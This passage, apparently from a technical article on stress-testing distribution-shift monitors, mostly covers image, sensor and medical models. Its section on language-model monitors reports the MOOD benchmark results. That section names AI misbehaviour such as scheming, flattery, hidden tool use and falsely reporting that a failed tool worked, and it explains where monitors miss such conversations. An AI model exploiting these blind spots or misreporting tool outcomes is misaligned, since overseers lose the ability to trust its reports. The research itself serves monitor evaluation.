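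Each row of readings gives a pattern of alarms, from which a tester can work backwards to what an unknown monitor probably measures.

| Dense | Rescaled | Noise | Dense, ordinary size | Noise, ordinary size | Probable cause of the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Unusual size |
| Flagged | Missed | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Active count, or another property that ignores scale |
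| Missed | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Flagged | Low similarity to the average input |
| Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Low confidence |

The exact miss rate helps show why a monitor misses a shift. With a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor whose score does not respond to a shift misses 95% of the shifted inputs. A miss rate close to 100% means that the shifted inputs look more normal to the monitor than ordinary inputs do. This happens with the cosine monitor on dense inputs, where a second alarm for unusually high values would catch the shift. Changing the threshold would not help the input count detect rescaled inputs, because rescaling does not change the count. The active count of a top-k sparse autoencoder, such as those of Karmacharya and colleagues, is fixed, so changing its threshold would not help in any column.

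These diagnoses are hypotheses, since monitors that measure different properties can produce the same pattern of results. The tester can check a diagnosis by changing only the suspected property. For example, if a monitor appears to respond to the number of active features, its scores should rise steadily across inputs with 5, 10, 20 and 50 active features and the same norm.

### Averages over different shifts

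The input count has an AUROC of about 1 on dense inputs, 0.5 on rescaled inputs and 1 on noise, which averages 0.83. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.83 on all three tests would have the same average, but it would detect every shift moderately well, while the input count can never detect a faulty sensor gain.

This also happens with trained networks. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on an ImageNet classifier with eight kinds of shifted image. Logit energy had an AUROC of 0.83 on handwritten digits and 0.15 on small CIFAR-10 photographs. The 0.15 is a strong signal in the wrong direction, and reversing the alarm for those photographs would give 0.85. The average over all eight kinds was 0.52, which would wrongly suggest that the score carries no information.

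Broader benchmarks confirm that results on one kind of shift transfer poorly to others. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tested recent detectors on five types of shift, found them unreliable, and attributed this to the field's focus on a few types. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for the inputs that each of ten strong detectors handled worst. All ten did notably worse under more than one type of search. Detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes were vulnerable to geometric changes, and some accepted any image of a certain colour.

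The worst inputs for one detector often didn't fool another built on different principles, so a list of one monitor's failures isn't a complete test for another. This is also a reason to combine different kinds of monitors, since they are less likely to miss the same inputs.

### Passes that come from size

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found this problem in a widely used monitor, the Mahalanobis distance. On an ImageNet classifier called SwinV2-B, the distance rose with the length of the feature vector for both ordinary and unfamiliar images. Lengthening the feature vectors of unfamiliar images made the monitor catch more of these images, and shortening the vectors made it catch fewer, even though the vectors' direction, which carries most of the information about content, stayed the same.

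Their analysis also helps explain why distance monitors often miss black and single-colour images. These images contain little variation, so they tend to cause little activity and produce short feature vectors, which the monitor scores as normal.

Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1, both when fitting the monitor and when using it. On SwinV2-B, this reduced the miss rate on the NINCO photographs from 58.2% to 31.3%. On three classifiers, the monitor had failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 unit tests on synthetic images, and with scaling it failed none. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the miss rate on NINCO fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

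The improved monitor's score doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, so, like other such scores, it cannot detect a pure rescaling of the features. A tester who ran only the noise tests would see a clear improvement and overlook the lost sensitivity to rescaling.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example of the same confusion. Ordinary data lie along the first axis, so a value on the second axis suggests a shift. But a large ordinary point at (10, 0.5) scores 0.5 on that axis, while a small shifted point at (0.3, 0.3) scores only 0.3. Measuring the angle from the first axis correctly gives the shifted point the higher score, 0.71 compared with 0.05. If a tester doubled the shifted point, it would score 0.6 on the second axis, and the original monitor would pass the test despite still having this weakness.

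The size of a feature vector can also cause false alarms. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a monitor could flag a perfect picture of a cat only because the picture's feature vector is unusually long.

The toy tests make activity larger, but Kang and colleagues found that real shifts often make it smaller. *DAVIS* (2026) reports the same pattern, whereas Müller and Hein find that whether activity grows or shrinks depends on the classifier. A monitor that passes the toy tests by flagging large activity could therefore miss most natural shifts on some networks.

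### Harmless misses and tuned thresholds

Because some misses are harmless, the tester should also report how many missed inputs the network answers wrongly. If a monitor misses 950 of 1,000 rescaled inputs but the network answers 940 of those correctly, only 10 wrong answers go undetected. A monitor on another network might miss only 300 inputs but leave 200 wrong answers undetected.

Mirrored photographs are probably a case of this kind. In the ImageNet tests of Jaziri and colleagues, every detector had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56 on them. Image classifiers usually train on mirrored copies of their pictures, so there is little reason to expect mirroring to cause an unusual reaction or a wrong answer.

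A good result can also mislead if the tester set the threshold using the shifted inputs, because that threshold may not suit other shifts. In the toy model, a threshold count of 25 lies well between the counts for ordinary and dense inputs. It causes practically no false alarms and catches every input at density 0.5, but it misses 87% of inputs at density 0.20. A threshold of 10, based on ordinary inputs alone, misses 0.2% at that density.

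A monitor can be tuned before anyone sets its threshold. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) describes an earlier detector that scored each layer separately, then used labelled shifted examples to set each layer's weight. If the test uses the same kind of shift as those examples, the result overstates how well the monitor will detect other kinds.

Some methods have a setting that cannot be chosen from ordinary data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a second model on sequences with randomly replaced characters, and someone has to choose the replacement rate. The paper recommends choosing it using a shifted dataset other than the one in the test, or simulated shifts. Rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of its experiments, so the exact choice mattered little.

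### Detecting a shift and identifying its type

Jaziri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a detector's score reveals what kind of shift has occurred. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a black patch in the middle, butterflies and handwritten digits. Most detectors separated these from ordinary images fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. But the scores for the five types overlapped heavily, and the detectors tended to rank the types in the same order, with adversarial and mirrored images closest to ordinary ones.

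Any single score misses some distribution shifts if different inputs can share the same value. In the toy model, inputs with feature 1 could become rarer and inputs without it more common, while the share of inputs with each number of active features stayed the same. An alarm based only on that number would go off exactly as often as before. The same argument applies to a list of scores unless the scores together identify each input uniquely, so adding scores can reduce the number of missed shifts but rarely eliminates them.

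The DISC method keeps many measurements of each input. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, trained only on ordinary data. DISC adds noise to an input at 10 or 20 strengths, has the model clean up each version, and compares the images before and after cleaning on pixel values, structure, texture, the features of another network and other properties. To decide whether to raise an alarm, DISC passes all the measurements to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores an input as unusual if few splits separate it from the rest.

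A small classifier was trained on labelled examples of each type of shift to test whether the type could be identified from the measurements. With five types, guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Measurements given to the classifier | Correct type, CIFAR-10 | Correct type, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One standard score | 32–53% | 17–23% |
| All standard scores together | 71% | 34% |
| DISC | 71% | 62% |

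On CIFAR-10, a classifier given the existing scores as separate inputs does as well as one given DISC, so the gain comes from having several measurements. On ImageNet, the existing scores add little even together, while the diffusion measurements nearly double the accuracy. On both datasets, the classifier needs labelled examples of every type, so it cannot identify a type that was not in its training data. Without labels, grouping similar DISC measurements gave the right type for only 51% of images on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

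When used only to flag shifted inputs, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.83 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.84 of the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet it reached 0.74, against 0.65 for the best standard detector. But it takes much more compute to run, because every input has to pass through the diffusion model many times.

The separate measurements on ImageNet show why several are useful. The table gives AUROCs.

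| Measurement | Black patch | Butterflies | CIFAR-10 photographs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Texture | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Structure | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| All DISC measurements | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Pixel error detects the butterflies but misses the black patches, while texture does nearly the reverse. The combined alarm doesn't fail on any of these four, but it does worse than texture alone on the black patches and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

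*Combine and Conquer* (2024) proposes a way to combine existing detectors that takes less compute. It converts each score to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary input would get a score at least as unusual. It then combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all scores and checks whether the total is too large for an ordinary input. The paper adjusts this method to account for correlated scores. According to the paper, combining detectors this way reduced the risk of catastrophic failure from relying on one detector.

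Like the summed scores in *TERMon*, this total can miss a shift that only one score detects. Suppose a rescaled input has a p-value of 0.001 for its norm and 0.5 for its active count. If the scores were independent, the combined p-value would be about 0.004, low enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. With nine scores at 0.5 instead of one, it would be about 0.16, too high to trigger an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues used a correction that amounts to multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of scores. For these ten scores, it gives 0.01, which still triggers an alarm, and it also shows which score detected the shift.

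### Topological uncertainty

Confidence and internal activity can react differently to the same shift. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that compares how strongly an input uses the connections in each layer with how strongly training inputs used them. The strength of the connection from unit i to unit j is the absolute value of its weight times the activity of unit i.

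A layer can have hundreds of thousands of connections, so the monitor keeps only a maximum spanning tree. This is the set of connections with the greatest total strength that links all units without forming a loop. It sorts the N strengths in the tree and compares them with the average sorted list for training inputs of the predicted class:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - \bar{w}_i)^2}.$$

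Topological uncertainty is the average of d over the layers. For example, if a tree has strengths 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the class averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, then d is 0.1. Doubling the layer's activations doubles the strengths and raises d to 0.71, so the score depends on the size of the activations.

The main test of gradual corruption inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. As more pixels were inverted, accuracy fell sharply and topological uncertainty rose, but the network's confidence stayed very close to 1. A monitor based on confidence would therefore have missed a severe failure that was visible inside the network.

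The score could have risen only because inverting pixels increased the norm of the input. The pictures are mostly black, with an average pixel value of about 0.13, so inverting 100 pixels nearly doubles the squared norm. The test therefore does not establish that the score detects a change in the pattern of activity. Restoring the original norm after inverting the pixels would separate the two effects.

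Confidence failed on some corruptions but not on blur. Blurring the digits lowered confidence along with accuracy, and topological uncertainty rose again. A tester who used only blur might have concluded that confidence was a good enough monitor.

On a CIFAR-10 network, topological uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.80 on uniform noise and 0.88 on Gaussian noise, compared with 0.32 and 0.27 for confidence. Its AUROC was much lower on photographs of textures, at 0.57. Lacombe and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees a link between the score and accuracy, although they saw one consistently in their experiments.

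*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) extended the idea to Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. The method draws several sets of weights and measures how much an input's tree strengths vary between them. Its alarm tests whether this variation has the same distribution across a whole set of new inputs as it does in ordinary data.

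Three networks, trained on house numbers, digits and pictures of clothing, were each tested on the other two datasets and on CIFAR-10. All nine comparisons gave p-values below 0.05. The paper describes the comparison of house numbers with CIFAR-10 as a miss, but its table gives a p-value of 0.026, which is below its 0.05 threshold. With a correction for nine tests, this result and one at 0.012 would no longer be significant. One control, which compared clothing with more clothing, gave 0.053, close to a false alarm.

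They also tested a graded shift by adding noise to the pictures of clothing. Detection rose with the strength of the shift. Both groups of images had noise with a standard deviation of ⅓, and only the mean of the noise changed, from 0 to as much as 0.5, so the experiment tested sensitivity to brightness rather than to the amount of noise.

When they added mild noise to the training images, the alarm detected the shift less often, which they interpret as greater robustness. That is plausible, but the alarm rate alone cannot confirm it. The extra misses were harmless if accuracy stayed high on the brighter images, but a drop in accuracy would mean the training had made the monitor worse.

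## Checking the tests against shift met in deployment

Tests on the toy model show how a monitor responds to a known change, but operators need to know how it responds to the changes their own network undergoes in deployment. To find out, a tester has to identify what could cause each artificial condition in practice, then check whether monitors that do well on the artificial inputs also do well on real ones.

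### Real causes of dense, rescaled and noisy inputs

Crowded scenes are the closest natural counterpart of dense activation. The BROAD benchmark, introduced in *Expecting The Unexpected*, includes 2,000 photographs that each show large objects from at least two of 17 ImageNet classes. A picture might show a knife and a hat, both familiar to the classifier, but a classifier limited to one answer may output only "hat". The benchmark also has a control set of similar photographs that each show only one of the 17 classes. Every detector performed near chance on the control set, so the detectors' response to the crowded pictures comes mainly from the combination of objects. Going from one object to two is still a small increase compared with the toy model's tenfold one.

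Language models have no such clear counterpart. Typos raised the number of active features, but harder questions and longer contexts made the last hidden state sparser, so a tester can't assume that a long document is a dense input.

Satellite navigation offers a real-world example of a shift in scale. A spoofer transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver compute a false position or time. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) tested how well four detectors separated recordings of genuine GPS signals from recordings of a spoofer at several power levels. Their AUROCs were 0.57 to 0.67 at the lowest power and fell below 0.5 at the highest, because a strong counterfeit looks healthier than the genuine signal. A classifier that becomes more confident as its input grows in magnitude fails in the same way.

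Jamming is a real-world example of noise, because a jammer drowns out the satellite signal with radio interference. Baweja also used recordings from Jammertest 2024, a national campaign in which the organisers jammed and spoofed receivers over the air. The receiver's automatic gain control, which adjusts amplification to the incoming power, was a strong indicator of attack. The size of the input alone can reveal the problem, as with unmatched noise in the toy model.

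Real faults are seldom as clean as the artificial inputs, so the tester should adapt the inputs to the faults that operators expect.

| Real cause | Closest test | How to adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in one picture | Dense activation | Combine two or three ordinary inputs |
| Blood glucose in mg/dL instead of mmol/L | Rescaling | Multiply only that measurement, by 18 |
| Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | Rescaling | Multiply by 1.8 and add 32 |
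| Pixel values of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | Rescaling | Multiply by 255 without clipping |
| Overexposed camera | Rescaling | Multiply, then clip |
| Radio interference or a failing sensor | Noise | Add noise to a real input, or corrupt part of it |
| Covered lens | Plain image | Use black, with slight sensor noise |
| Memory fault | Single huge value | Multiply one weight or activation |

### Shifts that none of the three tests imitates

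A photograph of an unfamiliar animal can have an ordinary number of active features, an ordinary size and all the structure of a normal photograph, so the three tests are little help in predicting whether a monitor will flag it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some monitors that were among the best on such photographs missed every black image, so good results on the photographs do not predict good results on the tests either.

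Labels can also change while the inputs stay the same, as in the spam-filter example. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that uses chest X-rays to predict which Covid-19 patients will die. As treatments improve, patients whose X-rays once indicated a high risk may survive.

Fluent text is a third gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes conversations in which a software function returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Each sentence is ordinary, and the only problem is that the reply contradicts the error. Random characters would be a poor substitute for these conversations, because almost any measure of how predictable the text is would flag them.

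### How well results carry over between types of shift

The BROAD benchmark lets researchers compare artificial and natural shifts directly. Its 12 datasets cover new classes, adversarial changes, computer-generated images, corruptions and pictures with several objects. The corruptions are blur, Gaussian noise, snow and increased brightness, each at the highest of five strengths. The benchmark's designers tested 17 existing scores on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for five of the scores on the transformer.

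| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corruptions | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Logit energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers was the best of the 17 scores on corruptions and the worst on images with several objects. It usually scored these images as more normal than ordinary ones, and it did the same on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.30. Activity that mixes two classes may lie closer to the centre of the training data, as activity on blank images seems to, but the paper does not test this.

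A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree in ranking the monitors. It is 1 if both put them in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For the 17 scores on the transformer, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.30 between corruptions and new classes, and 0.02 between corruptions and scenes with several objects. A monitor's results on corruptions would therefore have told a tester almost nothing about its rank on scenes with several objects.

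The designers combined eight scores by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to their values on ordinary images, so that an unusual combination triggers the alarm even if each score is normal by itself. This raised the average AUROC over the five types from 0.78 for the best single score to 0.84 on the transformer, and from 0.72 to 0.74 on the ResNet-50.

### New categories compared with new styles

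A monitor can pass a test on unfamiliar photographs by responding to their source. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to prevent this by taking 31,807 photographs in 637 classes from ImageNet-21k, whose creators had collected them in the same way as photographs of the 1,000 training classes. The selection excludes all living things, every class that contains or belongs to a training class, and classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins.

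The newer detectors lost their advantage when the out-of-distribution data came from the same source as the in-distribution data. On an older test set from another source, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.889 over 13 networks, against 0.846 for MSP. On the new set, both averaged 0.798, and the best of the nine detectors was less than one point ahead of MSP.

They then compared these new classes with sketches of familiar objects. A monitor that responded only to new classes would score the sketches as more normal, but all nine detectors tended to score the new classes as more normal. The AUROC for flagging the new classes over the sketches was 0.46 for MSP and 0.32 for ViM. This is a defect in a monitor meant to find new categories, but it is acceptable in one meant to report any departure from the training regime. The result also means that tests based on image quality are closer to what these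 detectors measure than tests based on content.

Their most useful control for stress tests is an untrained network. It has no training regime, so an ideal monitor would have an AUROC of 0.5 on everything. On five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, detectors had AUROCs above 0.5 for severely blurred photographs, below 0.5 for severely noisy ones, and near 0.5 for photographs of new classes. Simple image statistics can thus move a score up or down before the network has learned anything. A tester can run the noise test on an untrained copy of the network, and if the monitor separates the noise just as well there, its success is weak evidence about what the trained network has learned.

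### The colour of an artefact

Even a realistic artificial object can give a misleading result if the tester uses only one version of it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied artefacts such as ink marks and colour charts in medical and industrial photographs. They found that monitors tended to miss artefacts that did not resemble the part of the image the network had learned to use. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

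They labelled 11,355 images by artefact colour and tested 40 detection methods. Some of the networks classified skin lesions, which are mostly reddish. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. On real ink and colour charts, methods that read inner layers lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour differed from the lesions', while methods based on the output or the layer before it lost 1.5. These misses mattered because the ink also made the classifier less accurate, by about 20 points for purple and 9 for black.

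To show that the network's task causes the effect, they added small squares to chest X-rays. When they used a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, bright squares were 6.3 points easier to detect than dark ones. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, and with these, dark squares were 4.3 points easier to detect than bright ones.

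Changes in artefact colour mostly moved the activity in directions that already varied a lot in training, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to deviations in those directions. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods.

The study also contains encouraging evidence for artificial tests. To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black while keeping the texture. For the 39 methods with complete figures, the rank correlation between results on these charts and on real charts in dissimilar colours is about 0.87, far above the 0.02 between corruptions and crowded scenes. This was an easy test, though, because the recoloured charts are real objects in real photographs. One method still had an AUROC of 0.93 on the real charts and only 0.67 on the recoloured ones.

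A tester who adds artificial objects should start from real examples where possible and vary the objects' colour and brightness, because a single bright square could make a monitor look better than it is.

### Predicting how far a monitor will degrade

Baweja asked whether a tester could predict a detector's loss of AUROC before collecting any shifted data. He simulated navigation interference, weakened it in steps, and recorded how much AUROC 13 detectors lost. He then fitted a regression that predicts the loss from statistics available in the original conditions, including the AUROC and the overlap between scores for clean and attacked signals.

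The regression explained 47% of the variation in the simulated loss for a detector left out of the fitting, and 46% for a type of interference left out. The plan for testing the method on field data was fixed in advance. On the Jammertest recordings, where the shift was from a stationary receiver to a moving one, the regression explained 11% of the variation for an unseen detector. For an unseen type of attack, it did worse than always predicting the average loss. A smaller field dataset gave no clear result.

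Some of the simulated pattern thus also appears in the field, but not at the same size. The most practical finding is that a detector with a high AUROC and heavily overlapping scores is more likely to degrade, which a tester can check by plotting the scores. In the simulation, trained detectors that combined all five measurements also lost less on average than those that used one (0.013 compared with 0.033). This result is less certain in the field, where trained detectors can also pick up accidental patterns that a simulator does not contain.

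### Judging a monitor by shift or by errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should aim to detect the network's errors rather than shift, because operators need to reject wrong answers. A monitor should therefore be judged by how many wrong answers it catches, and an ideal one would flag every input that the network gets wrong and no others. Shift is only a stand-in for error, and it is poorly defined, since nobody can say how bright a photograph must be before it counts as out-of-distribution.

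Shift is an imperfect stand-in for error in two ways. A network can be right about a shifted input, in which case the alarm discards a good answer, and it can be wrong about an ordinary input, which a shift detector is supposed to accept. For example, if a network is 95% accurate on 1,000 ordinary images and 80% accurate on 1,000 brightened ones, a perfect shift detector flags all the brightened images. It catches 200 of the 250 errors, but 800 of its 1,000 alarms are on correct answers. When shift is rarer, a larger share of the errors occurs on ordinary inputs, where the detector misses them. With the same 1,000 ordinary images and only 100 brightened ones, it catches 20 of 70 errors.

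Guérin and colleagues measured the effect on 54 combinations of 27 shifted datasets and two networks. The datasets covered new classes, adversarial changes, and changes in brightness, blur and resolution. Even with new classes, where every answer on a shifted input is wrong, a perfect shift detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse on the other types of shift. They also compared six real monitors and found that the pairs that differed significantly at detecting shift were not the same as those that differed significantly at detecting errors. For instance, a box monitor caught the most errors but did not stand out as a shift detector.

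By contrast, *Expecting The Unexpected* suggests that there may be no need to choose between the two goals, because methods ranked similarly on both in BROAD. But its error test compares shifted images that the network gets wrong with ordinary images that it gets right. Some of the agreement follows from this design, because the test leaves out correct answers on shifted images and wrong answers on ordinary ones, where the goals conflict.

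The *ImageNet-OOD* experiments support Guérin and colleagues. MSP and ViM tied at finding new classes, but when Yang and colleagues also counted misclassified ordinary photographs as inputs to flag, MSP had an AUROC of 0.869 and ViM had 0.825. The largest logit was slightly better than MSP at finding new classes, but it did worse than MSP on this broader test because it scored more of the misclassified ordinary photographs as normal.

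The case for detecting shift is strongest where nobody can label errors in time. A hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis to be confirmed, while a shift alarm needs only the image. Known errors may also be a poor guide to later ones. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a monitor on the internal activity of a simulated robot's control network to recognise the steps before a failure when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Its AUROC on that shift was 0.972, partly because fitting and testing used the same starting positions. When the camera image jittered instead, its AUROC was 0.689.

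Mahato and Ren also rescaled the colour channels, and the robot failed in none of 100 episodes. Without any failures, they could not score the monitor as an error detector, though they could have scored it as a shift detector. The result is odd because the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. A tester who gets a result like this should look for another difference between the runs before concluding that rescaling is harmless.

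A stress test can report both how well a monitor catches wrong answers and how well it detects shift, but the two goals suit different data. On artificial inputs, the tester usually knows which answers are wrong and can count the errors that the monitor misses. On real traffic without labels, the tester can use the monitor only as a shift alarm, and its false alarms then include unusual inputs that the model answered correctly.

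Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting a monitor without the training inputs that the network gets wrong, because these are often outliers and widen the range that the monitor accepts. This raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

### Monitors for language models

Language models need protection against failures that their developers did not foresee, but examples are hard to collect because developers train on every failure they find. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests these monitors on seven kinds of bad behaviour that the training set leaves out.

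The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers added two shift scores to its output. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's last-hidden-layer activations on the new text and its activations on safe training conversations. The second is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on those conversations predicts the new text. The researchers gave the shift scores as much weight as they could without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. The table shows the share of bad conversations caught at a 1% false alarm rate by monitors based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

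| Behaviour | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

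The reported average rises from 38.8% to 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 45.7% with both scores. These averages also include familiar unsafe conversations, 91% of which the guard model already catches. Over the seven unfamiliar behaviours alone, the average rises from about 31% to 39%.

The gain is uneven, and no version catches even 10% of the conversations in the last three rows. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity, which they average over the whole conversation, hardly changes when only a few words are unusual. If 10 words in 1,000 have a surprise score of 8 and the others have a score of 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.06. A test with random text would miss this weakness because it changes every word.

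The shift scores also flag harmless conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance cut this to 7.6% and left the average share of bad conversations caught at 44.8%. Whether those alarms were mistakes depends on the monitor's purpose, since the guard model had never been tested on Swahili and flagging nothing did not prove that it could process the text.

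A few examples from deployment can also improve monitors first trained on artificial data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained activation probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, to recognise conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on real datasets, including medical transcripts and requests to use software tools.

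| Labelled examples from deployment | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.94 |
| 256 | above 0.97 |

Without such examples, the probes caught only about 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, despite the AUROC of 0.91. One flagged a remark about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. These probes detect a type of content rather than shift, but for both kinds of monitor, artificial data can provide a useful first version, and a small labelled sample from deployment may improve it more than a larger artificial test set would. The tester has to keep that sample out of the final test, and should rerun the stress tests on the updated monitor because the update changes which inputs it treats as ordinary.

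### A monitor for chest X-rays

Soin and colleagues built a system that monitors a stream of hospital X-rays without needing diagnoses. Every day it compares the last 30 days of examinations with a reference set. The comparison covers information stored with each image (such as the patient's age, the view and the exposure settings), the classifier's output scores, and the short code that a variational autoencoder makes of each image. The system measures shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numerical values and a chi-square statistic for categories. It then puts these measurements on a common scale and adds them up, giving more weight to those that tracked the classifier's accuracy on earlier data.

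Soin and colleagues tested their monitor on 11,509 X-rays taken at a Spanish hospital in 2014, with images from 2013 as the reference. The X-rays were real, but the researchers created the shifts themselves. In one test they replaced the images with ones that were hard for the classifier. In another they let in side-view X-rays, as if a filter had failed, and later removed all the frontal views, which the classifier was trained on. In a third they added X-rays of children. They report that the monitor's combined score broadly followed the classifier's AUROC.

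The shifts in two of the tests were easier to detect than a real failure might be. The difficult images in the first test were selected in the same way as other sets that had been used to choose the weights. In the side-view test, the system could read the view from the stored information. In practice, that information might be wrong, and might even be the reason the filter failed. The children's X-rays came without this information, so they better test whether the system can detect a change in the images themselves.

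The 30-day window also delays the alarm. If the number of examinations is steady, then ten days after a sudden change, only a third of the images in the window were taken after it. A hospital would therefore also need an alarm on single images.

### Ranking monitors on artificial and real shifts

To validate a stress test, the tester begins by collecting real shifts with known causes, for example from incident logs, equipment changes or a new site. Before running any monitor, the tester matches each one to the artificial condition that should imitate it and sets every threshold on the same ordinary inputs. Several monitors then go through both sets, and the tester ranks them by miss rate or AUROC on each. With n monitors and no ties, the rank correlation is

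$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between monitor i's two ranks.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on photographs of real obstacles on the road and on street scenes into which a generative model had painted unusual objects. As a worked example, the table gives their AUROCs for seven standard monitors, all on the same network, with ranks in brackets.

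| Monitor | Real obstacles | Artificial objects |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.80 (1) | 0.45 (7) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 (2) | 0.49 (6) |
| Entropy | 0.60 (3) | 0.61 (1) |
| Largest logit | 0.56 (4.5) | 0.56 (3.5) |
| ODIN | 0.56 (4.5) | 0.56 (3.5) |
| DICE | 0.50 (6.5) | 0.57 (2) |
| Logit energy | 0.50 (6.5) | 0.50 (5) |

After allowing for ties, the rank correlation is −0.48. With only seven monitors, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result doesn't establish that the order reverses. But nothing in the table supports using the artificial objects to choose among these monitors. Entropy does best on the artificial objects but has an AUROC of only 0.60 on real obstacles, where another monitor reaches 0.80. This difference is worth reporting beside the correlation, because it shows how much AUROC a tester would lose by relying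 on the artificial test.

Keser and colleagues also tested six monitors that model the distribution of features from general-purpose image networks. The correlation over all 13 monitors rises to 0.67. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the two groups, because all six beat all seven standard monitors on the artificial objects and most of the seven on the real ones. The artificial test can thus identify a clearly better kind of monitor even though it fails to rank the standard ones, so the tester should calculate the correlation among the monitors that operators are choosing between.

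Their weather tests show that the details of an artificial shift matter. For eight image networks combined with the same type of density model, the rank correlation between results on artificial and real fog is 0.60, but for rain it is only 0.16. The artificial rain consists of drops on the lens, while the real photographs show rain in the street. At a 5% false alarm rate, three of the eight networks missed none of the artificial rain but missed 34%, 35% and 58% of the real rain. The best network on real rain missed 22%.

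If the rankings disagree, the tester should compare the artificial inputs with the real ones before discarding the test. The inputs may differ in size, in strength or, as with rain, in what has changed. After adjusting the artificial inputs, the tester should check whether the rankings agree on a real shift that wasn't used in the adjustment. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester should resample whole incidents rather than frames, because a thousand frames from one failed camera are only one example of camera failure.
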